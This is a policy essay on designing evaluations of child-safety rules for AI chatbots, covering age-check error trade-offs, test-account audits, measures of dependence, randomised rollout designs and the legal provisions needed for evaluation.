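A company can usually make an age check miss fewer minors by letting it wrongly restrict more adults. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. On a lenient setting, the check misses 20% of the minors (20,000) and wrongly restricts 2% of the adults (18,000). On a strict setting, it misses 5% of the minors (5,000) and wrongly restricts 10% of the adults (90,000). If the company reported only the number of minors missed, the check would seem four times better on the strict setting, even though it wrongly restricts five times as many adults.

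Company records don't show users' true ages, so an independent tester needs volunteers whose ages it has confirmed. It should report results separately for ages close to the cut-off, where mistakes are most likely.

A chatbot can also recognise a child without protecting them. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,050 scripted experiments on five popular chatbots whose policies barred under-13s, though Google's allowed them with a parent's consent. When the supposed child stated an age or school year, the chatbots estimated the age correctly 93% to 99% of the time. When the child only gave hints, such as asking about a primary school science project, accuracy was 19% at first and 42% after more hints. None of the chatbots blocked a child they had identified. Regulators should therefore count the children who keep using the adult version, whether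 or not the system could recognise them.

### How a test-account audit works

In a test-account audit, researchers pose as users of a set age and record what a service shows or says to them. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, used a close relative of this method to test 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations. They worked in five steps:

1. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17 and described what a safe reply should include.
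2. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, following the clinicians' outline.
3. At chosen points, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. In one copy the teenager might accept an offer of help, and in another decline it.
4. A second language model scored the replies against 22 safety criteria. Clinicians scored 30 conversations themselves to check its judgement.
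5. The researchers ran everything twice, with and without an instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that safety came first.

To evaluate a law, researchers would repeat the same conversations before and after it starts, and in places with and without it.

The instruction cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures to discourage emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and failures on romantic and sexual boundaries fell from 26% to 5%. But a regulator who saw only the overall rate would miss that the chatbots mishandled indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time with or without the instruction.

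The overall rate isn't the chance that a conversation goes wrong, either. Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, and there were about nine versions of each. If failures were independent, a chatbot that failed in 6% of conversations would fail in

1 − 0.94⁹ ≈ 43%

of scenarios. In practice failures cluster, and where the teenager accepted outside help, the failure rate without the instruction was 19.9%. The counting rule can more than double the apparent failure rate, so a regulator should fix it before the audit.

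The scoring is also imperfect. The scoring model's judgements matched those of most of the clinicians 91% of the time, but most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied. For the 58 replies where clinicians agreed that a criterion applied, agreement about quality was only moderate, at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Companies could do well in a badly designed audit by making their chatbots refuse to discuss anything painful. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), which draws on interviews with 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, warns that existing safety tests can miss replies that would harm these young people in practice. Scoring should therefore penalise a reply that offers no support, as the *SAFE-Teen* criteria do.

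Companies can also fix how their chatbots respond to the prompts that testers are known to use. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that chatbots have become much better at responding to explicit statements such as "I want to end it". *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) tested ten therapy and companion bots. All reacted to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity". Auditors should keep some test scenarios secret and replace them regularly.

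An audit's results depend as much on which chatbots it tests as on which prompts it uses. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 chatbots on scenarios in which teenagers described suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use. Two paediatricians, who didn't know which chatbot had written which reply, rated 83.3% of general assistants' responses as appropriate, compared with 22.2% of companion chatbots' responses. An audit limited to the biggest assistants would make the market look much safer than it is.

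Auditors should also use the apps that children use. Mock and colleagues connected directly to the underlying models, so they couldn't test safeguards that companies add to their apps. Education Week (2025) reported that two companies complained that an audit by Common Sense Media (2025) had overlooked some of their protections, and that Meta said the tests came before important updates. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN came closer to real conditions by opening accounts for 13-year-olds in the US and Ireland. Eight of the ten chatbots they tested helped with planning violent attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

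Finally, a small number of test conversations can't show that a chatbot is safe. If it replies safely in all 100 test conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

### An audit before and after a crackdown

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, show what an audit can reveal about a government's intervention. They studied Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese short-video apps, where some recommended videos sexualised minors or promoted self-harm or dangerous stunts. After surveying 683 adolescents about their habits, they created accounts for supposed teenagers, collected the videos that the apps recommended, and trained a model to identify harmful ones. They tracked two accounts from before a national crackdown in September 2025 until three months after it:

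| Share of recommended videos that were harmful | July 2025 | October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account with no history | 14.64% | 2.90% | 3.13% |
| Account with some likes and follows | 12.92% | 3.14% | 3.90% |

The fall is large and looks similar on both accounts, so the crackdown probably reduced what a passive viewer would see. But there were only two accounts and no comparison with a service outside the crackdown. July is also during the summer holidays, when different videos may be popular.

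We can't tell how much harmful content remained. In tests, the model wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of harmless videos, and errors at that rate could account for nearly everything it flagged in October. But it flagged none of 8,551 videos shown in the apps' restricted Youth Mode, so its error rate depends on the material.

A user's actions can matter more than the average feed. In December, another account opened the comments on more than 50 harmful videos, without liking or posting anything. The next day, about 51% of the videos recommended to it were harmful, which an audit of passive accounts would have missed.

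Chatbot audits need the same kind of persistence. In *SAFE-Teen*, failures by chatbots without the safety instruction rose by about 12 percentage points when a teenager pushed back against a refusal, both for mental health diagnoses and for help with substance misuse.

### What scripted conversations miss

An audit can't show how often real children get into the situations it tests. A 50% failure rate on hints of suicide matters far more if one child in 100 has such a conversation each month than if one in 10,000 does. An audit also can't show what a child does after reading the chatbot's reply.

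Scripts also reproduce long relationships poorly. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 3,363 young people typed into 88 AI apps. On a typical day of using an app they sent six messages, but the highest count was 2,865. A 20-exchange test is long enough to cover the typical day but far too short to cover the heaviest. Clinicians checked whether the simulated teenagers in *SAFE-Teen* sounded real, but no adolescents did.

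### Asking children or logging their phones

Survey answers about chatbot use differ considerably from device logs. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people described their chatbot use and then donated their conversation histories. When asking for advice or a decision was among someone's three main uses in the logs, that person had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other kinds of use.

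Children may be even less open about some uses. In the typed messages, sexual role-play appeared on 11% to 19% of the days that under-12s used an AI app, depending on age. Their parents had installed monitoring software, so other children might do this more often, or less often if parents tend to monitor children they already worry about. The software recorded what was typed on the device, possibly by a sibling, but not the chatbot's replies.

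Logs also show that use is uneven. Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, followed 6,488 young people between September 2024 and April 2025. Those who used AI apps spent an average of 2.37 minutes a day on them, but the median was about 11 seconds and the heaviest user averaged nearly three hours. These figures mostly count time spent typing, so they understate time spent reading, and use has probably grown since. Still, a two-hour daily limit would have directly affected very few of them.

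Logs can also miss children who report using chatbots in surveys. About 20% of 10- to 12-year-olds in that study had used an AI app, but in an Internet Matters survey reported by The Decoder, 58% of British 9- to 12-year-olds said they used chatbots. The two samples came from different countries, and the logs didn't cover school laptops or chatbots built into apps such as Snapchat.

Each company's records are even narrower. Among the young people Maheux and colleagues followed, more used PolyBuzz, a little-known companion app, than used Character.AI. If a rule moved children from Character.AI to PolyBuzz, Character.AI's records would show only that they had left.

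A measure of night-time use needs to cover the whole phone, because a child who closes a chatbot may open another app. In another logging study, US adolescents spent an average of 50 minutes on their phones between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. on school nights, mostly on social media, according to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026).

Logs can't show why children use a chatbot or how they feel about it, so evaluators need survey answers as well as logs, ideally from the same people. OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked users' survey answers to an automated analysis of their conversations. But the answers came only from users who chose to respond.

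### Can researchers measure dependence in minors?

Time spent is a poor guide to dependence. One pupil may use a chatbot for two hours of homework and never miss it, while another who spends ten minutes a night telling it secrets may depend on it. Researchers therefore use questionnaires. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) quotes one item: "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots".

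The best candidate measure for minors so far is a five-item scale of emotional dependence. *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence* (Wei, Chueng and Liu, 2026) tested it on 5,855 participants and found that the items measure a single trait, separate from time spent with chatbots or use of them for tasks. The scale also worked the same way for both sexes and at different stages of school, so evaluators can compare those groups fairly. But these tests don't show whether children with high scores come to harm, or whether a child's score falls when the child becomes less dependent, and evaluators need to know both.

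The alternatives have less support. The review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* found at least seven questionnaires, each backed by only a few studies. One of them, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, was developed with 1,040 Taiwanese adults. Testing in minors has begun, for example in *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale*, which covers Chinese school students. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* adapted a questionnaire about dependence on other people by replacing the person with an AI. Five experts judged the new items relevant to adolescents, but that doesn't show that dependence on an AI is like dependence on a person.

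These scores also don't reliably separate dependent children from the rest. The eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, for example, has no clinical cut-off, according to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*. A regulator can use it to compare average scores, but not to show that a rule cut the number of dependent children by a third.

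A rule could also change how children answer questions about dependence without changing how dependent they are. A child who has just lost a companion chatbot may score higher because they feel upset about it for the first time. Another may score lower because the questions no longer seem to apply. Evaluators should therefore follow the same children, including those who stop using chatbots, for long enough to see whether an early change lasts.

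### What trials chose to measure

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, shows how much the choice of outcome matters. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

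By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. An evaluator who had chosen only one of these outcomes would have reported a benefit or a harm, depending on the choice. But the trial doesn't show that the chatbot caused either change, because every participant used one and the season may have played a part.

The comparison between types of conversation is more reliable, but its results are also mixed. People assigned personal conversations ended up lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but less dependent on the chatbot. The difference in loneliness was only 0.03 points on a 1-to-4 scale, and participants' starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.77.

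People who used the chatbot longer were lonelier and more dependent. But Fang and colleagues didn't assign how long people used it beyond the daily minimum, so the loneliness may have come first, as it may have in the Gallup survey. This result therefore only weakly supports a time limit.

A better test of whether chatbots affect people needs a group that doesn't use one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which reports 183 participants, the two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. But a trial of that size can reliably detect only fairly large effects, of at least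 about 0.4 standard deviations if researchers compare only final scores.

Chatbots designed for support may do more good. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) assigned 977 university students to an AI support programme, group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety had fallen more and wellbeing had risen more in the AI group than in either of the others, and the advantage remained three months later.

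The youngest students in that trial were 18, and nobody seems to have run a comparable trial in adolescents. The closest study, *I am here for you* (2025), examined which style of chatbot appeals to adolescents, not how using one affects them.

Any effect on children's wellbeing will also be hard to detect in an average across all children. If 5% of children used chatbots heavily and a rule improved only their wellbeing, by 0.3 standard deviations, the average would rise by 0.015 standard deviations. Detecting that with 80% power would take about 70,000 children in each group. Comparing only heavy users would take about 175 in each group, as long as researchers had identified them before the rule began.

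### Why deaths can't be the main test

Preventing suicides is among the most important aims of the new laws, but suicides are too rare to show quickly whether a rule works. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year and a rule reduces that to 9. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of person-years needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²
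= 7.84 × 0.00019 / 0.00001²
≈ 15 million.

One person-year is one teenager followed for one year. California has roughly 2.5 million residents aged 13 to 17, so a study would need about six years of data from both California and a comparison group of the same size. It would take longer in practice because suicide rates also change for other reasons. Companies would have replaced their models many times by then.

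A 10% fall is also a lot to expect. If chatbots contribute to 2% of teenage suicides and a rule prevents half of those, the rate falls from 10 to 9.9, and detecting that change takes about 1.6 billion person-years in each group. So if a study found no change in deaths, we would learn almost nothing about whether the rule had saved lives.

Self-harm treated in hospital is more common than suicide, which makes it easier to study. If the rate were 300 per 100,000 and a rule cut it by 10%, a study would need about 500,000 person-years in each group to detect the change. But hospitals may record self-harm differently from year to year, and most of it will have nothing to do with chatbots.

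Regulators should still investigate individual deaths, because they may be able to tell from the conversation logs which safeguard failed. Reports of serious incidents are useful for the same reason. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports, of which 126 involved ChatGPT. ChatGPT also has far more users than other chatbots, so its higher count doesn't mean it is more dangerous. The number of reports will also rise with publicity, and a company can keep its own count low by not looking for incidents.

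Surveys can find less extreme harms, but their results vary widely. In one survey of 3,466 US adolescents, 47.1% reported at least one chatbot-related harm and 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. In another, by Myers and colleagues, 9% reported harmful experiences. The surveys asked different questions, which could explain much of the gap.

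### Counting the costs

A regulator should measure the support a rule takes away as carefully as the harm it prevents. About 19% of Americans aged 12 to 21 have used chatbots for help with sadness, stress, anger or anxiety, and roughly 60% of those users tell nobody, according to *Nearly One in Five U.S. Adolescents Use AI Chatbots for Mental‑Health Advice*, Particle.news' summary of a survey by McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). If a rule ends that support, parents and doctors may never notice. Evaluators should ask children where they turn when distressed, with "nobody" as one of the answers, before the rule takes effect and ask the same children again afterwards.

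That question is also the best measure of help-seeking. The count of crisis referrals that California will require is a weaker measure, because a company can raise it by showing a helpline whenever someone types "sad". The count may also fall either because fewer children are in distress or because the chatbot has become worse at detecting distress.

Losses of privacy are easier to count. Companies can report how many people handed over an identity document or face scan, how long they or their contractors kept it, and whether any of it leaked. Evaluating the rule can also reduce children's privacy, since researchers may need to read their most personal conversations. In the study of typed messages, the researchers removed names and published invented examples instead of children's own words.

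Regulators need to know how many adults a company wrongly restricted, how long those adults took to regain access, and how many gave up. To detect whether children move to unregulated services, regulators need a panel of children's devices that covers small companion apps and models that run without an operator.

Some groups of children are too small for a general survey to measure precisely. In the Gallup survey, about 7% of young people had no strong in-person friendship. A general survey of 2,000 would include about 140 of them, so the margin of error would be about eight points on a question such as whether they had anyone to turn to. Evaluators should recruit extra children from groups like this and report their results separately, even when the average looks good.

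### A short set, soonest first

These are the measures a regulator should require, in the order in which they could show a change. The times are rough estimates.

1. **Within weeks:** the share of unsafe or unhelpful replies in independent audits, including hints of self-harm, sexual role-play and repeated pressure, and the numbers of minors missed and adults wrongly restricted.
2. **Within three months:** time on all chatbots, night-time use of the whole phone, and moves to other services, all from a panel of children's devices.
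3. **Within six months:** the share of distressed children who turn to a person, a chatbot or nobody.
4. **After a year or more:** emotional dependence and wellbeing, with separate results for children who were heavy users or at higher risk before the rule.
5. **After several years:** self-harm treated in hospital. Investigations of individual deaths should begin on the first day.

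## What evaluation should a regulator require before a chatbot rule starts?

A regulator should require companies to apply a new chatbot rule to a randomly chosen group of children's accounts before the rest. The accounts still waiting then show what would have happened without the rule. Australia's evaluation of its social media law has no such comparison group, and its researchers expect to lose most of their sample. Chatbot companies can change each account's settings separately and already record how long people use each one, so a regulator can avoid both problems if it plans the study before the rule starts.

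A January review by Britain's science and technology department (DSIT, 2026) found a lack of high-quality causal evidence on how chatbots affect children's mental health. It recommended developing experiments together with young people.

### Five designs, best first

| Design | Possible when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random start dates for accounts | A company can switch the rule on for one account at a time | Children may use another account or device |
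| 2. Staged start across providers or regions, in an order drawn by lot | Everyone on a service or in an area must have the same rule | Usually too few providers or regions |
| 3. Age cut-off | The rule stops at a certain age and companies know users' true ages | Needs a very large sample |
| 4. Comparison across states | Some states have the rule and companies don't apply it everywhere | States differ in other ways |
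| 5. Before-and-after tracking | Always | Can't separate the rule from anything else that changed |

When start dates are random, the two groups initially differ only by chance. Both also get each new AI model on the same day, so nobody can mistake the effect of an update for an effect of the rule. This design suits time limits, break reminders, and restrictions on memory or notifications. It works better for private chatbots than for social media, where restricting one teenager also affects that teenager's friends.

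Some rules can't start account by account, for example because a company has to rebuild its whole service to comply. The regulator can then randomly choose which providers or regions start first. Splitting six providers into two groups of three allows only 20 possible draws, so even the clearest result, with all three early providers doing better than all three late ones, would happen by chance one time in 20. Splitting ten regions into two groups of five allows 252 draws, so regions are the better choice if companies can reliably tell where users live.

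Even after a rule has fully started, evaluators can compare children just young enough to be covered with those just too old. This method, regression discontinuity, estimates the rule's effect from fitted lines at the age cut-off, so it needs about four times as many people as comparing two averages to be equally precise. A large chatbot company could supply that many, whereas the Australian study had 87 teenagers for one of its main outcomes.

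Comparing states requires less cooperation from companies, but it fails if they change their products nationwide. Before-and-after tracking is the last resort, and a regulator that uses it should at least collect weekly data for a year before the rule starts.

### A limit on long sessions, worked through

Suppose a country plans to make chatbots end a child's session after an hour and wait 30 minutes before starting another. The British government is considering mandatory chatbot breaks for under-18s, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

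The companies record baseline daily minutes for every under-18 account in January and February. Heavy use means more than seven hours a week, and 10% of the accounts exceed that. At the end of February, an outside evaluator draws the two groups. The limit starts on 1 March for the first group and 1 September for the second.

A child might have accounts with three companies, and limiting only one account would achieve little, so all three companies need to put the child in the same group. If they learn a user's age from a signal sent by the phone's operating system, as California allows, that signal could also carry a randomly chosen group letter. The same letter would apply to any new account on that phone.

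**Sample size.** The regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in heavy use from 10% to 9%. The number of accounts needed in each group is

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 0.01² ≈ 13,500.

If half of the children avoided the limit and the fall was only half a point, the study would need about 55,000 children in each group. A survey of that size would be impossible, but a study of that size is a modest request to make of a company with a million young users.

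The main outcome is the share of accounts in heavy use between weeks 21 and 24. The evaluator also needs a panel of children's devices to see whether children moved to other chatbots. If daily time on all chatbots has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the evaluator needs about 2,250 children in each group to detect a five-minute change.

Recruiting enough children will be hard. When eSafety invited 3,036 families to have a child's phone use tracked, 940 agreed, 318 installed the software and 127 were still active about six months later. At that rate, keeping 4,500 children in a panel means inviting about 108,000 families. The evaluator should invite families through the chatbots themselves and have them install the software before the draw that assigns them to one of the two groups. The families who accept won't be typical, but the two groups will be similar to each other.

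The evaluator must also ask about harm. Suppose 10% of children say they have nobody to turn to when distressed. A survey of 500 children in each group could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 5 percentage points or a rise of at least about 6. If a limit left an extra 2% of children with nobody to turn to, the survey would probably miss it. Detecting that increase reliably would take about 3,800 children in each group.

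The evaluator publishes its analysis plan before the draw that randomly assigns accounts to groups. It counts every account in its assigned group, including accounts that closed and those of children who evaded the limit. Dropping inactive accounts would leave out the children who had gone elsewhere. The evaluator also reports separate results for children who were heavy users in January and February.

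**Stopping rule.** A safety board independent of the companies and the regulator reviews the results after six and 12 weeks. If children under the limit are clearly worse off, the board suspends the limit. If the children still waiting are clearly worse off, the limit starts for everyone immediately. Both decisions must require much stronger evidence than usual, such as a difference that chance would produce less than one time in 1,000. At the usual 5% level, an evaluator who checks five times and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of a false alarm.

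Serious incidents need a different procedure, because a single death may reveal a fault that would not show up in averages. The board should be able to order a company to fix such a fault immediately in both groups.

**Decision threshold.** The limit will interrupt homework as well as late-night conversations, so the regulator decides in advance that it isn't worth keeping unless it cuts heavy use by about one point. With 13,500 accounts in each group, the margin of error is about 0.7 points. Three possible results lead to different decisions:

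| Estimated fall in heavy use | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 0.3 to 1.7 | Keep the limit |
| 0.5 points | −0.2 to 1.2 | Continue the comparison for three more months |
| 0.2 points | −0.5 to 0.9 | Drop or redesign the limit |

In general, the regulator keeps the limit if the whole interval is above zero and its upper end is at least one point. It drops or redesigns the limit if the whole interval is below one point, and otherwise collects more data. Even if heavy use fell, the regulator would not keep the limit on that basis if a device panel showed that the lost time had moved to other chatbots, or if a survey showed a clear rise in the share of children with nobody to turn to.

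The comparison ends once the second group starts. Six months is long enough to measure time use, but probably not emotional dependence or wellbeing. The regulator could keep a small group, also chosen at random, waiting for a full year.

### What British trials have tried

The British government came close to running such an experiment with social media. In 2026 it announced a pilot of bans, curfews and time limits in 300 homes to "assess impact" on sleep, family life and schoolwork (UK Government, *Children and parents to pilot social media bans, time limits and curfews*). DSIT's *Social media restriction pilots*, published that July, reports the results and warns that the study was not designed to establish causal effects.

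The researchers interviewed 309 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents, then interviewed nearly all of them again after a month of restrictions. One group could use each social media app for 15 minutes a day, another had no access between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m., a third removed the apps, and a fourth changed nothing.

Many teenagers under restrictions reported better sleep, mood and concentration, and more time with their families. Those with a curfew reported better sleep most consistently, although many used social media more before the curfew began or after it ended. Teenagers also said they felt cut off from friends, particularly in the group that removed the apps. Some switched to laptops or old phones.

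The pilot can't show how much of this the restrictions caused, because the researchers put each family in the group it felt most comfortable with. Parents who chose to remove every app may have already been the most worried, or the best at enforcing rules. Letting families choose also makes it hard to compare how well they kept to each restriction. About 70% of those who removed the apps followed the rule completely, compared with 43% of those with the 15-minute limit, but a family assigned to remove the apps against its wishes might have been much less likely to comply.

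DSIT's pilot already had four groups, a baseline and second interviews with 99% of participants, so random assignment would have made it a randomised trial at almost no extra cost. With only about 76 teenagers in each group, the trial could have reliably detected only effects of around 0.45 standard deviations or more, far larger than most effects in this field. But it would have given fairer evidence about which restriction families can tolerate, which matters for any time limit on chatbots.

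A much stronger trial is under way in Bradford, England. According to its public registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), researchers aim to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 10 to 12 schools. They randomly assign year groups to use an app that either limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., or only records use. Every school has at least one year group in each condition. The main outcome is anxiety after six weeks.

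Restricting whole year groups means that most of a pupil's friends face the same limit, unlike in the government's pilot. But pupils in a year group share teachers, exams and quarrels, so each extra pupil adds less information than an unrelated child would. Suppose that 2% of the variation in anxiety is between year groups and there are 36 year groups of 125 pupils. The trial is then about as informative as one with

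4,500 / (1 + 124 × 0.02) ≈ 1,300

unrelated pupils, and could reliably detect an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations. Adjusting for each pupil's earlier anxiety should improve on that. But the experiment in which adults left Facebook raised wellbeing by only 0.09 standard deviations, so if the effect on anxiety is equally small, the Bradford trial could miss it.

The trial has no results yet. In June, Born in Bradford, the research programme that runs it, expected to finish collecting data before Christmas 2026. But under the July register entry, pupils can join until the end of March 2027. A pupil who joined on the last day would finish in mid-May, two weeks before Britain bars under-16s from social media accounts.

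That ban starts nationwide on 26 May 2027, according to *Childhood first* (2026), an announcement from DCMS, the British culture and digital department. A single national start date rules out the two best designs, so Wellcome, a charitable foundation, is funding ten studies of the ban that use the remaining designs. The studies will cost £9.3 million and involve more than 300,000 young people, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026).

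All ten teams are collecting data before the ban and following young people for at least a year, according to Sebastian, Wellcome's head of mental health evidence, in *We must study how the social media ban impacts youth mental health*. One team will compare Britain with countries that have no similar restriction, and another will compare under-16s with older people whom the ban doesn't cover. A team at University College London will survey about 12,000 people aged 11 to 18 and look at what changes at 16. If their ages are evenly spread, only about 750 will be in the six months before their sixteenth birthday and another 750 in the six months after. By itself, the comparison around age 16 could reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, although the surveys from before the ban should help detect smaller ones.

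Britain is about to make a similar mistake with chatbots. Alongside its social media ban for under-16s, the government plans to bar under-18s from romantic AI companions from May 2027 (Smalley, 2026, *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media*). A 14-year-old would lose access to both in the same month, and researchers surveying 14-year-olds could not tell which loss had changed how they slept or felt. The chatbot rule's effects would be easier to see among 16- and 17-year-olds, who keep their social media accounts, but ministers also plan default overnight curfews for them. Starting the chatbot rule six months later, or in some regions first, would make it much easier to evaluate.

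### When companies act first

Companies sometimes create natural experiments by restricting what children can do before a law requires it. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats in late 2025, and OpenAI began predicting users' ages so that ChatGPT could treat probable minors differently.

Character.AI's restriction applied to all users it knew were minors, so researchers would need to compare them with young adults or with children who used other chatbots. They would also need to track which services the children used afterward. The device panel in which PolyBuzz had more young users than Character.AI stopped collecting data in April 2025, so it could supply a baseline but no data from after the restriction.

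Age prediction allows a better evaluation design. Suppose a company's software scores each account from 0 to 100 for how likely the user is to be a child, and restricts every account that scores 50 or more. Users who score 49 and 51 are very similar, but only those who score 51 are restricted. Researchers can compare the two groups using regression discontinuity, which avoids a serious problem with comparing 17- and 18-year-olds, who may differ because the older ones have left school or home.

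The estimate would apply only to users whose age was hard to estimate with the software, and some of them would be adults. Many adults would prove their age and regain full access, so researchers would have to group accounts by their original score. Companies therefore need to keep those scores and record every change to the threshold, because researchers can't reconstruct the comparison without them.

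Voluntary restrictions also complicate evaluations of later laws, because a baseline collected in 2027 will describe children whose access some companies have already limited.

### What the law has to supply

Existing laws provide for very little of this:

| Law | What it requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's minimum age for accounts | An independent review within two years of the start | A deadline that allows for the final evaluation |
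| Britain's power to restrict children's access to online services | Research by Ofcom, if ministers ask for it when making the rules | A duty to evaluate the rules afterwards |
| California's companion chatbot laws | Annual counts of crisis referrals, and safety audits of large companies | A measure of whether children are better off |

Australia has the strongest clause, but it schedules the review too early. The review is due by December 2027, and eSafety expects to publish its final evaluation report in early 2028. The reviewers will have results from earlier surveys, but may have to reach a conclusion before seeing the complete study. A better clause would set the review for three months after the evaluator publishes its final report, with a fixed deadline to prevent indefinite delay.

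In Britain, the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* (2026) lets ministers limit how long children can use an online service and at what times of day. It sets deadlines for ministers to propose the first rules, but its online safety provisions set no date for checking whether those rules worked. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Ofcom has told the government that it will report on children moving to other services during the social media ban's first year. That commitment is useful, but Ofcom made it in a letter, so it is easier to forget than a legal duty.

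The Act allows ministers to choose which services a rule covers and when each requirement takes effect, so they could probably stagger the start date across providers without new powers from Parliament. Giving individual children random start dates may need clearer legal authority, because a company that delayed protection for some users might otherwise be breaking the rule.

A chatbot law should also require companies to supply data from before the rule starts. For the session limit, six months of daily minutes for each account would be enough. For other rules, companies might have to record something new, such as how often a child dismisses a break reminder. The duty to collect data must therefore begin well before the rule does, and companies should have to keep the same definitions throughout. If a company stopped counting voice conversations as sessions halfway through, recorded use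 could fall even if no child had changed their habits.

*Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how access to company data could work. The proposal is meant for courts that order social media companies to reduce harm, but most of it would also suit a regulator. Outside researchers would review a company's experiments, repeatedly survey users of its service and of rival services, and report separately on the heaviest users, such as the top 1%.

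The proposal also requires each company to keep a "holdout" group that gets no product updates for a period, typically six or 12 months. Comparing this group with everyone else would show whether the company's many small changes had made users better or worse off overall. For chatbots, a holdout is riskier than delaying a single rule because an old model may respond worse to a suicidal teenager than its replacement would. A company would therefore have to give the holdout group safety improvements too. Lubin and colleagues allow exceptions for changes that would be unethical to withhold.

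The evaluator should be independent of the companies and the regulator. In Australia, eSafety enforces the minimum age and also runs the main evaluation of it. Stanford's researchers and an academic advisory group reduce the risk of bias, but a disappointing result would still reflect on eSafety's enforcement. A national statistics office or research council could choose the evaluator instead. The contract should let the evaluator publish whatever it finds and require it to register its analysis plan before the rule starts.

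The evaluation also needs funding. Britain's ten social media studies depend on a charity that chose to fund them. According to DCMS, the government is giving Ofcom an extra £20 million next year from fees on the industry. A similar fee could pay for evaluation. The money should go through the public body that chooses the evaluator, so that no company can threaten to withdraw it.

### Is it fair to make some children wait?

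Parents may reasonably object if a regulator leaves some children unprotected to run a study, especially when the safeguard almost certainly helps, such as a chatbot refusing to give a child instructions for self-harm. No evaluator should withhold safeguards like that. Audits using test accounts can show whether they work without leaving any real child at risk.

A session limit is different because nobody knows whether it does more good than harm. It might help a child sleep, or it might cut off a frightened child in the middle of a conversation. Children also have to wait for ordinary laws to take effect. California's two-hour daily limit doesn't start for any child in the state until July 2027, and nobody will learn anything from the delay unless researchers use it to collect baseline data.

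Very few children need to wait longer than the rest, because the two groups can differ in size, unlike those in the worked example. If a company has 500,000 young users and starts the limit for nearly all of them, the group that waits needs only about 7,150 accounts, or 1.4% of the total, to give the same 80% chance of detecting a one-point fall.

Regulators can also compare two forms of protection, so that every child gets one. Half of the children might get a firm stop after an hour and the other half a reminder they can dismiss. This would show whether the firm stop is worth the extra disruption, but not whether either measure is better than nothing. Regulators can do this kind of work, since Ofcom has already run several randomised trials of default settings, some involving children.

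### Who controls the experiment, and who sees the logs?

Companies would have to carry out the experiment, and they may prefer a particular result. A company that dislikes the limit could make it easy to evade, or send extra notifications to the children subject to it. A company that wants to look responsible could count minutes differently in the two groups.

The evaluator can prevent much of this by drawing the groups itself and setting up test accounts in both. The accounts should behave identically except for the limit. The evaluator also needs the right to inspect raw records. It can use the device panel to independently check the company's figures for the same children.

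Independent surveys matter because a company's figures can be accurate but misleading. Lubin and colleagues cite a report in which Facebook found that only 0.08% of content views were of content that broke its rules on bullying and harassment, while 11% of 13- to 15-year-olds said that someone had bullied them in the past week. These figures can both be true, since a teenager who looks at 1,000 posts a week would see almost one such post on average. But a regulator who saw only the first figure would think bullying was rare.

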